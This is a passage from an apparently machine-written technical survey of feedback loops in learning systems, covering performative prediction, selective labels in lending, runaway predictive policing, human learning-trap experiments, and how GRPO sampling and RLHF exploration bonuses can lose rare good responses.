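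With equal feedback for all videos, retraining recovers the relative sizes of the signal's values but not the values themselves. The limits of 0.667 and 0.4 both differ from the true signal of 1, but a video with half the signal would end up with half the prediction, so the ranking is correct. With unequal feedback, the ranking can be permanently wrong. Under Hardt's formula for this case, a video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2 ends with a prediction of 0.25, while one with a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.7 ends with 0.333, so the worse video ranks higher.

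Hardt also applies the idea to language models that developers train partly on the output of earlier models. Unlike RLHF, this training copies text without scoring it. Suppose people ask a clarifying question in 10% of ambiguous conversations and the model never does. If a tenth of each new training set comes from people and the rest from the latest model, the model asks in 1% of these conversations after one round, 1.9% after two and 2.7% after three, and the rate approaches 10%. With no human text, the rate stays at zero. The recovery requires ambiguous conversations to keep appearing in the data, but the model's own output need not contain any questions.

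How fast the gap to the human rate closes depends on whether developers keep old data. If they discard it each round, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. If they keep it all in a growing pool, and a tenth of each addition comes from people, the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

### What happens below a cutoff

Hardt's theorem assumes that deployment preserves support, meaning that every kind of case that could appear before can still appear afterward. The platform can show a video a million times less often, but it can't stop showing it entirely. The proof finds the best prediction for each kind of case separately, with the error on each video weighted by the video's share of the data. Any positive weight leaves the same prediction with the smallest error, but a weight of zero makes all predictions for that video equally good.

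Hardt does not work out this case, so this example is an inference from the update rule. Suppose the platform never shows videos with a prediction below 0.1, and retraining leaves a prediction unchanged when no new data arrive for it. The video with a signal of 1 again starts at 0. Nobody sees it, so its prediction stays at 0 instead of rising to 0.2 and then 0.34. If it had started at 0.1, its prediction would have risen to 0.27, then 0.389, and eventually approached 0.667. A small difference in the starting prediction therefore has a permanent effect, as it can for a greedy learner. A penalty does not help, because it only changes how strongly predictions respond to data. The example also assumes that data on other videos do not affect this prediction. A model that learned from features the videos share might still correct it.

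Hardt's theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. For training on one sample at a time, Hardt proves convergence under the stronger condition that the features of the cases vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, whichever model is in use. An extinguished behavior can satisfy the main theorem's condition and still be far too rare for this kind of training to correct its value in a reasonable time.

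Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a cutoff can make retraining go wrong even if nobody reacts to the model. Their example could describe a lender whose applicants are 90% renters and 10% homeowners, all of whom would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. It gives owners a score of θ and renters a score of −θ, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, and the lender would accept everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only owners. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, where the model predicts as strongly as it can that renters would default, even though none ever has.

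The proposed remedy includes rejected applicants in training and assumes the worst about them, within limits set by the repayment rates of similar accepted borrowers. For example, if the probability of repayment can change by at most 0.15 per unit of difference between applicants, someone 0.4 units away from accepted borrowers with a 50% repayment rate must have a probability between 44% and 56%. In a simulated loan market based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method produced results close to those of a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from the stable one, and reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

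The method depends on a number, here 0.15, that a lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues found that setting this number 50% too high or too low did not noticeably affect the error. They estimated it from data on a small group of applicants whom the lender had accepted at random.

### Police patrols and the urn model

A model's decisions can also skew the data it learns from, and therefore its predictions, without cutting off any source of data completely. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that sends one officer each day to one of two neighborhoods, A or B, and aims to patrol each in proportion to its share of crime. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, marked with its neighborhood. Each day the city draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer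 to the neighborhood marked on it. If the officer discovers a crime, the city adds another ball for that neighborhood.

If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the city never finds this out. Its allocation settles at a random split, and the starting balls determine how likely each split is. If the city starts with one ball for each neighborhood, every split is equally likely.

If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%. Suppose B already has 90% of the recorded incidents, so the officer visits it nine times as often as A. B's expected share of new incidents is then (0.9 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10), or 90.8%. That pushes B's share of all recorded incidents above 90%, which leads to still more visits. B's share also tends to grow from any other split, because the records aren't adjusted for how often the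 officer visits each place.

This rule ends up favoring the option with the truly higher rate, unlike a greedy learner after a run of bad luck. But it exaggerates the difference, since B should get only 52.4% of patrols. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal, because a city that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would do best to send the officer to B every day.

Residents' reports reach the city wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the runaway effect but do not eliminate it, even if they are exactly proportional to crime. Under their formula, A gets 46.4% of patrols when reports and discoveries have equal weight, close to the correct 47.6%, but 29% when reports have a weight of only 5%.

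The correction is to record each crime the officer finds with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's share of patrols. If the officer goes to B 90% of the time, the city keeps 10% of discoveries from B and 90% of those from A. New records for B and A then arrive at rates of 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9, a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the crime rates. Residents' reports don't need this filter. The method requires no change to the prediction software, but it discards data. With equal crime rates, the city keeps half of its discoveries if it splits patrols evenly and about 2% if it splits them 99 to 1. The method can't work if the officer never visits one of the neighborhoods, because there are no discoveries from that neighborhood to filter.

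Ensign and colleagues tested this on data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. They compared the neighborhood that had the most recorded incidents (609) to the runner-up (379) and to a randomly chosen neighborhood (7). These counts set the starting numbers of balls. For the true crime rates, they used estimates of daily drug use, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents, respectively. The top neighborhood had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but its estimated drug use was about 1.6 times as high. If patrols are allocated in proportion to estimated drug use, the top neighborhood should get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random one.

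They ran each simulated urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days, removing old balls at a rate of 1% per day. With discoveries alone, the urns converged to sending every patrol to the top neighborhood. With equally weighted reports, they still settled on the wrong shares. The formula for urns without disappearing balls gives those shares as 59.9% and 65.9%. With the correction, the urns appeared to converge to the right shares.

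The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. With filtered inputs, they fluctuated considerably around those shares.

All these simulations assume that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true rates. Real reporting is uneven, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may then fail. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, tried to limit the problem by selecting patrol areas based on predictions of homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby.

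*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that feedback concentrated police in certain areas. Predictive policing was still fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing, another way of choosing where to patrol. But predictive policing's bias grew faster in most scenarios, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

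### How strong the feedback is in a given deployment

The proofs derive the effects of feedback of a given strength, and in the simulations the researchers choose the strength. A platform, a lender or a police force therefore can't use either to find out how strong the feedback is in its own case.

If even a few people react to a model's predictions, a model retrained on the resulting data may do much worse on the wider population than on its training data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) used records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Within two weeks, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed. If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the gap could be as large as 0.30 in log loss, a measure on which always predicting 50% scores 0.69. The 3% who changed account for 0.29 of that 0.30.

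This is an upper limit, and the actual difference may be much smaller. When the wider population also reacts, in the worst case people in the training data behave as the model predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until its wider release. Rodemann and colleagues present the German figures only as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

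In Hardt's model, a developer can calculate the feedback from two rounds of retraining. The prediction for the video rose by 0.2 and then 0.14, and the ratio of the second increase to the first is 0.7, the true value. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If the video also became more popular for unrelated reasons, so that the signal contributed 0.25 instead of 0.2 in the second round, the second increase would be 0.19 and the developer would estimate the feedback at 0.95. The prediction for the video below the cutoff never changes, so the developer can't calculate a ratio for it.

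## Experiments with people who see only the results of their own choices

A laboratory experimenter sets the payoff of every option and so knows when a participant is wrong about one, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The experimenter can also show some participants only the result of the option they chose (partial feedback) and show others the result of every option (full feedback). If a mistake lasts under partial feedback but not under full feedback, the missing results probably sustain it.

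### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used this hot stove effect to explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk. They proposed that anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will drift away from risky options, even without the dislike of risk that is usually given as the explanation.

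Suppose one option always pays 5 and another pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, so both average 5. A learner starts with the risky option and switches to the safe one once the risky option's average falls below 5. Half of all such learners get 0 on the first try and switch immediately. The others switch as soon as their zeros outnumber their tens. None of them return, because the safe option keeps paying 5 and they no longer see what the risky one pays. After 100 rounds 92% have switched, and eventually all of them do. If they could see the risky option's result in every round, whatever they chose, 54% would prefer it after 100 rounds.

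*Learning to deal with risk* simulated two types of adaptive learner from economics facing the same kind of choice. The options differed only in how widely their payoffs varied, and the learners became risk averse on average.

### When the learner only samples less

A bad impression often reduces contact without ending it. A firm that has had poor experiences with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it cannot fill its positions from elsewhere. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that reduced contact is enough to bias the firm's beliefs.

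In Denrell's example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and averages them all. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners have a negative final average. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, on average, after ten more payoffs, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more. Final averages are biased downward for any distribution of payoffs if a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it fades as the total number of observations grows.

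Giving less weight to small samples does not fully solve the problem. Denrell considers learners who know how good such options tend to be and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most are still too pessimistic. In one simulation with noisy payoffs, 57.7% came to believe that their option was worse than average, although only half of the options were. The pessimists were less certain of their beliefs because they had made three observations, while the optimists had made twelve.

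### Bad outcomes or small samples?

People who learn from experience tend to rely on small samples (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010), which usually miss rare outcomes. Experiments by Barron and Erev had suggested that relying on small samples affects choices more than the hot stove effect does. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) repeated three of their problems with 42 students in Kyoto. For each problem, a student chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons, saw only what the chosen button paid, and earned 0.3 yen per point. The last two columns show how often students chose the button with the higher average.

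| Problem | Button with the higher average | Other button | Barron and Erev | Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points, 80% of the time | 3 points every time | 63% | 48% |
| 2 | 4 points, 20% of the time | 3 points, 25% of the time | 51% | 55% |
| 3 | 32 points, 10% of the time | 3 points every time | 28% | 22% |

Problem 1 separates the two explanations. Someone who remembers two results from the risky button has a 64% chance of remembering no zeros, and will then prefer that button to a sure 3 points. The hot stove effect instead pushes people away from the risky button, because an early zero can make them stop trying it. In Problem 3, people should avoid the risky button under both explanations. Fujikawa concluded from the 48% in Problem 1 that the two effects are about equally important and roughly cancel out.

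That conclusion depends on comparing different people in different laboratories, and Fujikawa's experiment had no full-feedback group. A dislike of risk would also lower the rates in Problems 1 and 3. Some students' choices fit none of these explanations. Two of the 42 never pressed the risky button in Problem 1, so no bad result from it could have discouraged them. One of those two pressed it in every round of Problem 3.

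Fujikawa's review of other experiments provides better evidence. People clearly give too little weight to rare outcomes when they see what both buttons would have paid. When they see only their own results, they still neglect rare good outcomes, but it is no longer clear that they neglect rare bad ones. This is expected if small samples affect choices under both kinds of feedback, while the hot stove effect occurs only when people see just their own results. A fixed dislike of risk would not depend on whether people see the other button's result.

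Denrell describes the experimental support for the hot stove effect as good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, write that the version with a single uncertain option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In their own experiment, they found a similar bias in a task whose payoffs involved no chance.

### A trap without bad luck

Rich and Gureckis asked 101 people to collect honey from cartoon bees that differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as spots and six legs. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. When people avoided a bee, those in the full-feedback group learned whether it had been dangerous, and those in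 the partial-feedback group did not.

A participant who notices only the spots will find that half of the spotted bees sting. Harvesting from spotted bees loses 4 cents on average, so avoiding them all is the best rule for someone who ignores the legs. But a participant who follows this rule never again harvests from a spotted bee with two legs, so they cannot learn that those bees are friendly.

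After 64 rounds, participants took a test without feedback. The full-feedback group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the partial-feedback group 71.5%. Several details count against rival explanations:

- If the partial-feedback group had simply disliked risk, it should not have approached more bees than the other group in the first 16 rounds, as it did. Rich and Gureckis infer that these participants valued the information.
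- General carelessness would have caused mistakes with both kinds of bee. By the end of training, the two groups avoided dangerous bees about equally well, but the partial-feedback group also avoided more friendly ones.
- In the test, the partial-feedback group's choices fit a one-feature rule 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group, so its mistakes were systematic.

The partial-feedback group did not earn significantly less, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every bee and often got stung.

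Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with ALCOVE, a model of human category learning that adjusts how much attention it gives to each feature. The trap lasted only when the model both adjusted its attention and received results solely for the bees it approached. When it received the same number of results for randomly chosen bees, no trap formed. The simulated trap therefore arose because the model's choices determined which results were missing, not because of the amount of feedback. No human group received randomly chosen feedback, so this comparison was made only in simulation.

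The loop in the clarifying-question example began with misleading ratings, but here every result was accurate. Participants undervalued some friendly bees because they generalized from too few features. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) tested 456 people on a three-feature version of the task and found that the order of accurate results can make this mistake more likely. The researchers told participants that combinations of features predicted which bees were safe. One group met a dangerous bee before it had seen every type of safe bee, which made a single feature look sufficient. Another group saw all the safe types first. The table gives the percentage of each group that followed each rule in the final test.

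| Order of the early bees | One-feature rule, full feedback | One-feature rule, partial feedback | Two-feature rule, full feedback | Two-feature rule, partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% | 72% | 48% |
| Danger before all safe types | 8% | 42.7% | 72% | 40% |
| All safe types before danger | 3.7% | 28.9% | 83.8% | 54% |

In total, 13 of 230 people with full feedback ended up with a one-feature rule, compared with 70 of 226 with partial feedback. The gap took time to develop. In a regression covering all the rounds, feedback had no significant overall effect, and its interaction with practice was barely significant (p = 0.049). Liu and colleagues also estimated that partial feedback narrowed participants' attention, but they inferred attention from the same choices they wanted to explain.

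### Attempts to prevent the trap

Full feedback works well in this task but is often unavailable outside the laboratory, so researchers have looked for remedies that work with partial feedback. In their 2015 simulations, Rich and Gureckis tried giving each bee distinctive markings, so that the model would treat it as an individual, and hiding random features, so that the model would have to use others. After 20 blocks of 16 rounds, distinctive markings brought the model close to its performance with full feedback, and hiding features helped somewhat. After only four blocks, distinctive markings helped slightly and hiding features made performance worse.

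These remedies largely failed with people. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) tested both, along with a third that made the outcomes partly random. Fewer than 25% of the participants with partial feedback in that study learned the two-feature rule, according to *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021). Remedies that made the one-feature rule less common also made the two-feature rule less common, so participants had more trouble learning any rule. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, showing all the safe types first reduced the use of one-feature rules in one replication but never made the correct rule more common than a random order did.

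Li and colleagues had more success with different payoffs. In the usual version of their task, most bees give 1 point and the dangerous combination takes away 3. They reversed this, so that most bees took away 1 point and one combination gave 3. Among 215 people, the reversal made the odds of using the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule about eight times higher in the final test with partial feedback. In a second experiment with 198 people, the reversal again made the one-feature rule less common, but only 27% learned the two-feature rule, compared with about 23% under the usual payoffs. Telling participants in advance how many bees were dangerous made no significant difference by the final test.

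Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention to the features. The payoffs could also explain the result more simply, and these experiments do not rule that out. After the reversal, approaching a bee with a relevant feature will gain 3 points half the time and lose 1 point half the time, for an average gain of 1. Someone who notices only that feature will approach all of these bees and keep seeing the losses that contradict the rule. The reversal turns mistaken avoidance into mistaken approach, so people get the feedback they need to correct the mistake.

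Greater willingness to explore also seems to help. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies in which preschool and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better.

### From people to trained models

Denrell's result applies to any system that averages scores and collects fewer of them for options that start badly. Suppose raters approve of 80% of an assistant's clarifying questions. A developer has two questions rated, then ten more if raters approve of both, or one more otherwise. On average, the developer will estimate the approval rate at 73.6%, even though the assistant never stops asking questions.

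The attentional trap may also affect language models, since ALCOVE is a neural network and fell into it without any human dislike of stings. An assistant that gets poor ratings for asking about clear requests could also stop asking about ambiguous ones, if training does not distinguish the two kinds of request. Generalization in the puzzle game with the hammer restored a behavior that the model had never tried on a particular obstacle, but with the bees it spread avoidance to cases that had never gone badly. Because ALCOVE imitates how people shift attention, these simulations do not show how often language models generalize in the harmful direction.

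The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to language models. Participants made between 64 and 400 choices in each task, forgot earlier results and perhaps got bored. They also approached more bees when that was the only way to learn about them. In ordinary RLHF, a language model samples responses from its current probabilities, and it does not favor doubtful responses in order to learn about them unless developers build that into the training.

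Developers can sometimes provide full feedback by having raters score both a question and a direct answer to the same request. This can backfire if the scores cover only immediate results. Otto and Love found in *You don't want to know what you're missing* that showing people the reward they would have received from the other option made their choices much worse when the option with the higher reward at each step was worse in the long run. Similarly, a clarifying question looks worse than a direct answer when raters see only one turn, even if it would lead to a better result later.

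## Calculations of how training samples miss rare behaviors in language models

For language models that learn from group sampling, we can calculate how often the sample misses a good response and what then happens to that response's probability.

A hypothetical model answers a math problem correctly by a common method 49% of the time and by a rare but equally valid method 1% of the time. The other 50% of the time, it gives one of fifty wrong answers, each with a probability of 1%.

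### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a share q of the group is correct, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A correct response therefore has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and each of the seven wrong responses has an advantage of −0.38.

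When the responses are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and every numerator is zero. (Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) If the model solves a problem with probability m, a group of N responses gives no reward signal with probability m^N + (1 − m)^N. For groups of eight, that is less than 1% if m is 0.5, but 99% if m is 0.001.

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so this problem mostly affects training with automatic checks. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so if an assistant gives eight direct answers with scores between 0.70 and 0.71, training will still favor the ones near 0.71.

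### What happens to a response outside the sample

A language model gives each option a score z and, through the softmax function, a probability proportional to e^z. The simplest update adds each sampled response's advantage, times a small step size, to its option's score. The full formula also subtracts a term from every option's score for each response, but these terms cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The score of an unsampled option therefore stays the same. Its probability can still change because all the probabilities must sum to one.

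Suppose a group of eight samples contains the common method four times and four different wrong answers. If the update raises the common method's score by 0.1, it lowers the score of each sampled wrong answer by 0.025. The common method's probability rises from 49% to 51.5%, and the rare method's falls from 1% to 0.95%. The 46 wrong answers outside the sample fall by the same proportion, because neither they nor the rare correct method appeared in the group. The model's accuracy still rises from 50% to 52.5%.

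The rare method can also gain probability. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and uses the common method 29% of the time, lowering the wrong answer's score by 0.1 and raising the common method's score by 0.1 increases the rare method's probability from 1% to 1.04%. An unsampled option loses probability when the rewarded responses are, on balance, more probable than the penalized ones, which is likely when correct responses are similar and errors are varied.

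Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyze a related update in which the score itself can fall:

change in score = (step size / N) × p × (reward − S)

Here p is the option's probability, and S is the sum of probability times reward over the distinct options in the sample. An unsampled option counts as zero reward, so its score falls whenever S is positive. In the math example with rewards of 1 and 0, S is 0.49. Plyusov and colleagues show that the total probability of correct responses can increase while the unsampled correct ones become less likely.

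### The chance of missing a rare correct response

Missing the rare method matters only if the group also changes the model, which requires a mixture of correct and wrong responses. If t is the probability of the rare correct method, the chance that a group has mixed rewards but omits that method is

(1 − t)^N − (m − t)^N − (1 − m)^N

The first term is the chance that no response uses the rare method. The other two terms subtract the chance that every response is wrong and the chance that every response uses the common method. For m = 0.5, t = 0.01 and N = 8, this gives 0.923 − 0.003 − 0.004, or 91.6%.

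| Group size | Omits the rare method | Has mixed rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| 32 | 72.5% | nearly 100% | 72.5% |
| 128 | 27.6% | nearly 100% | 27.6% |
| 512 | 0.6% | nearly 100% | 0.6% |

With these values, the chance peaks at groups of seven. Pairs often have identical rewards, which leave the model unchanged, while groups of several hundred usually include the rare method. Groups of intermediate size nearly always change the model, usually without including the rare method.

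The formula counts groups but does not measure how far each one moves the model. A developer with eight rollouts could also divide them into four pairs, which would contain about two such misses on average, compared with 0.92 for a single group of eight. The formula alone is therefore not enough to determine which group size loses the most.

Plyusov and colleagues tested the pattern in a simulation with 128,000 options, of which 10,000 were correct. The correct options started with a combined probability of about 63%, and a typical one had a probability of about 1 in 16,000. After 1,000 updates, the total probability of correct options had risen for every group size. But with intermediate groups, it was concentrated on a small subset, and most correct options had become less likely. Small groups preserved more of the correct options but learned slowly. Only groups of 131,072 samples, which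 would include a typical correct option about eight times, preserved nearly all of them throughout. The group sizes that produce these effects depend on the starting probabilities, so they do not carry over to language models.

### Group size in a trained language model

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on math problems. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 responses is correct. Pass@256 also counts solutions that the model finds only occasionally. The table shows averages over six math benchmarks.

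| Training | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, reference penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |

Pass@256 was lowest with groups of eight, as expected if groups of intermediate size miss the most. F-GRPO, the proposed remedy, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the share of correct responses and γ is usually 0.5. Advantages shrink to 94% of their original size in a group with one success in eight, and to 35% in a group with seven. Training therefore reinforces solutions the model already finds easily less strongly. F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra rollouts, and pass@256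 also improved in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms.

Simply lowering the learning rate to match the average reduction in the size of the advantages raised pass@256 to 69.2%, which accounts for 5.1 points of that 6.2-point gain. On benchmarks outside math, the weighting raised pass@256 from 55.9% to 63.3%, while the lower learning rate raised it to 57.9%. The untrained model scored 70.5% on math, so F-GRPO mostly avoided a loss and did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

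An experiment with mazes suggests that missed alternatives are only part of the cause. Each maze had one accepted path, so there was no rarer correct path to miss. Early in training, GRPO still often reduced the chance of finding that path within many attempts, though the chance later recovered. Updates on some mazes apparently made the model less likely to solve others. The weighting helped here too, since final pass@256 ranged from 76% to 97% across group sizes with γ at 0.5, compared with 67% to 77% with GRPO.

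### Checks that make mistakes

So far, the check has always been right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study checks that sometimes reject good responses and accept bad ones. Their analysis depends on the difference

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of good responses that the check accepts and the false-positive rate is the share of bad ones it accepts. Since acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, J is also the difference between the average rewards of good and bad responses. GRPO divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability of a bad response and η is the step size, the simplest version of the model gives

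rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Bad responses die out if J is positive, but if it is negative, good responses die out and more training makes the model worse. If J is zero, there is no systematic change.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and randomly altering the verdicts of its tests. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. After two passes through the training problems, it was 20.8% with unaltered verdicts, 13.4% with J at 0, and 0.16% with J at −0.1. The theory also predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, only more slowly. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since accuracy with J at 0.3 had reached only about 15% or 16%.

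The theory assumes one true-positive rate for all good responses. A rater who dislikes clarifying questions violates that assumption, and extending the calculation to separate approval rates shows why a good overall J can be misleading. Suppose an assistant's responses to ambiguous requests are:

| Response | Share of responses | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Useful clarifying question | 10% | 20% |
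| Good direct answer | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong guess | 50% | 40% |

The true-positive rate is the average approval of the first two kinds, weighted by their shares, which is 76%. J is therefore 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36, and the theory predicts that training will work. Training does reduce wrong guesses. But the average response has an approval rate of 58%, so training also penalizes clarifying questions, each more strongly than a wrong guess.

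Once the assistant stops asking questions, the raters' measured true-positive rate rises to 90% and J rises to 0.50, although the raters have not changed. A developer who estimates J from the assistant's current output would see the problem appear to shrink as the questions disappear. Measuring approval separately for each kind of response, on a fixed set of examples, would avoid this.

Rad and colleagues also find that a perfect check does not protect rare good responses in their model, even with unlimited samples. In the math example, both methods earn the same reward, but the common one starts with 98% of the correct responses, so its score rises faster and its share of them approaches 100%. This seems to conflict with the simulation in which very large groups preserved nearly every correct option. The likely reason is that each correct option in that simulation started below 0.05%. Under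 the equations, the probabilities of such rare options diverge very slowly, so 1,000 updates may have been too few to show the effect.

### Waiting for a good response to appear by chance

Training on pairwise preferences also depends on what the policy samples. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. In its online version, the current policy generates both responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because a new kind of response appears only by chance. They prove that the number of rounds online DPO needs can grow exponentially with 1/β, where β is again the strength of the reference penalty.

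Their proof uses one prompt with two possible responses, a good one worth 1 and an ordinary one worth 0.5. The reference model gives the good response with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 268,000 when β is 0.01. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so in nearly every round it produces the ordinary response twice. Comparing a response with itself provides no information, so the policy doesn't change. After 134,000 rounds, there is still about a 37% chance that the good response has never appeared. If β is 0.005, the same chance remains after 36 billion rounds.

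The penalty would allow the change. With β at 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good response by e^50 and gives it almost every time. The only reason the learner doesn't reach this policy is that it has no comparison showing that the response is better.

This is a worst case. The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference model and the optimal one. Both fit the uninformative data equally well, and the proof assumes that the learner keeps the reference model. The proof also leaves out learning from other prompts, which might reveal the value of the good response.

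### Bonuses for trying something else

Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which adds a bonus to DPO for policies that give low probability to responses already drawn from the reference model. In the two-response example, the bonus breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy, which gives the ordinary response a far lower probability. The learner switches to that policy and produces the good response in the next round. If that response had been worse, the learner would have found out from the new comparisons. Upper confidence bounds apply the same principle to bandits.

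The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, the smallest number C for which a single distribution can give every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. In the example, coverability is at most 2, however small β is. XPO's guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best policy for its objective in every round, which probably becomes harder as β shrinks.

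The experimental evidence for XPO is weak. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat benchmarks, while DPO without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift such results by 3 or 4 points, which is more than either gain. They also used a β of 0.1, slightly too large for their proof about passive exploration to apply.

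Another weakness of XPO's guarantee is that the number of comparisons it requires grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute this to comparisons against weak opponents. If two responses score 5 and 6 points more than the reference model's, raters prefer them to it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling the two apart takes many comparisons. Raters comparing the two directly would prefer the better one 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore periodically replace the opponent with a newer version of the policy and base the bonus on the chance of winning. They prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

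Some bonuses do not encourage exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) examine a formulation that favors reward models under which some policy could earn a high reward after subtracting the reference penalty. They prove that with the standard penalty, training leads to the same policies with or without this bonus. The proof covers a formula from other work. The paper groups XPO with those methods, but XPO's bonus does change the policy in the two-response example. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that more strongly encourages responses the reference model rarely produces. Their bonus treats rarity in the reference model as a sign of missing feedback, and this sign can become inaccurate as training collects more ratings.

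Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the exploration bonus on the feedback the developer has already collected. They warn that a policy may abandon a kind of response after a few bad ratings and leave the error uncorrected for many rounds. Their method represents each pair of responses as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activations, and the bonus shrinks as comparisons of similar pairs accumulate. In the simplest case, the bonus after n such comparisons is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), so 99 comparisons reduce it to a tenth of its initial value.

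To save computation, the practical version calculates this bonus only for pairs already in its records. If the assistant has never asked a clarifying question, the records contain none, so the bonus can bring such questions back only through their resemblance to other responses. Resemblance can also do harm, because if the model's activations are similar for questions about code and football, many comparisons of code questions will shrink the bonus for football questions.

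### What a penalty toward the reference model keeps

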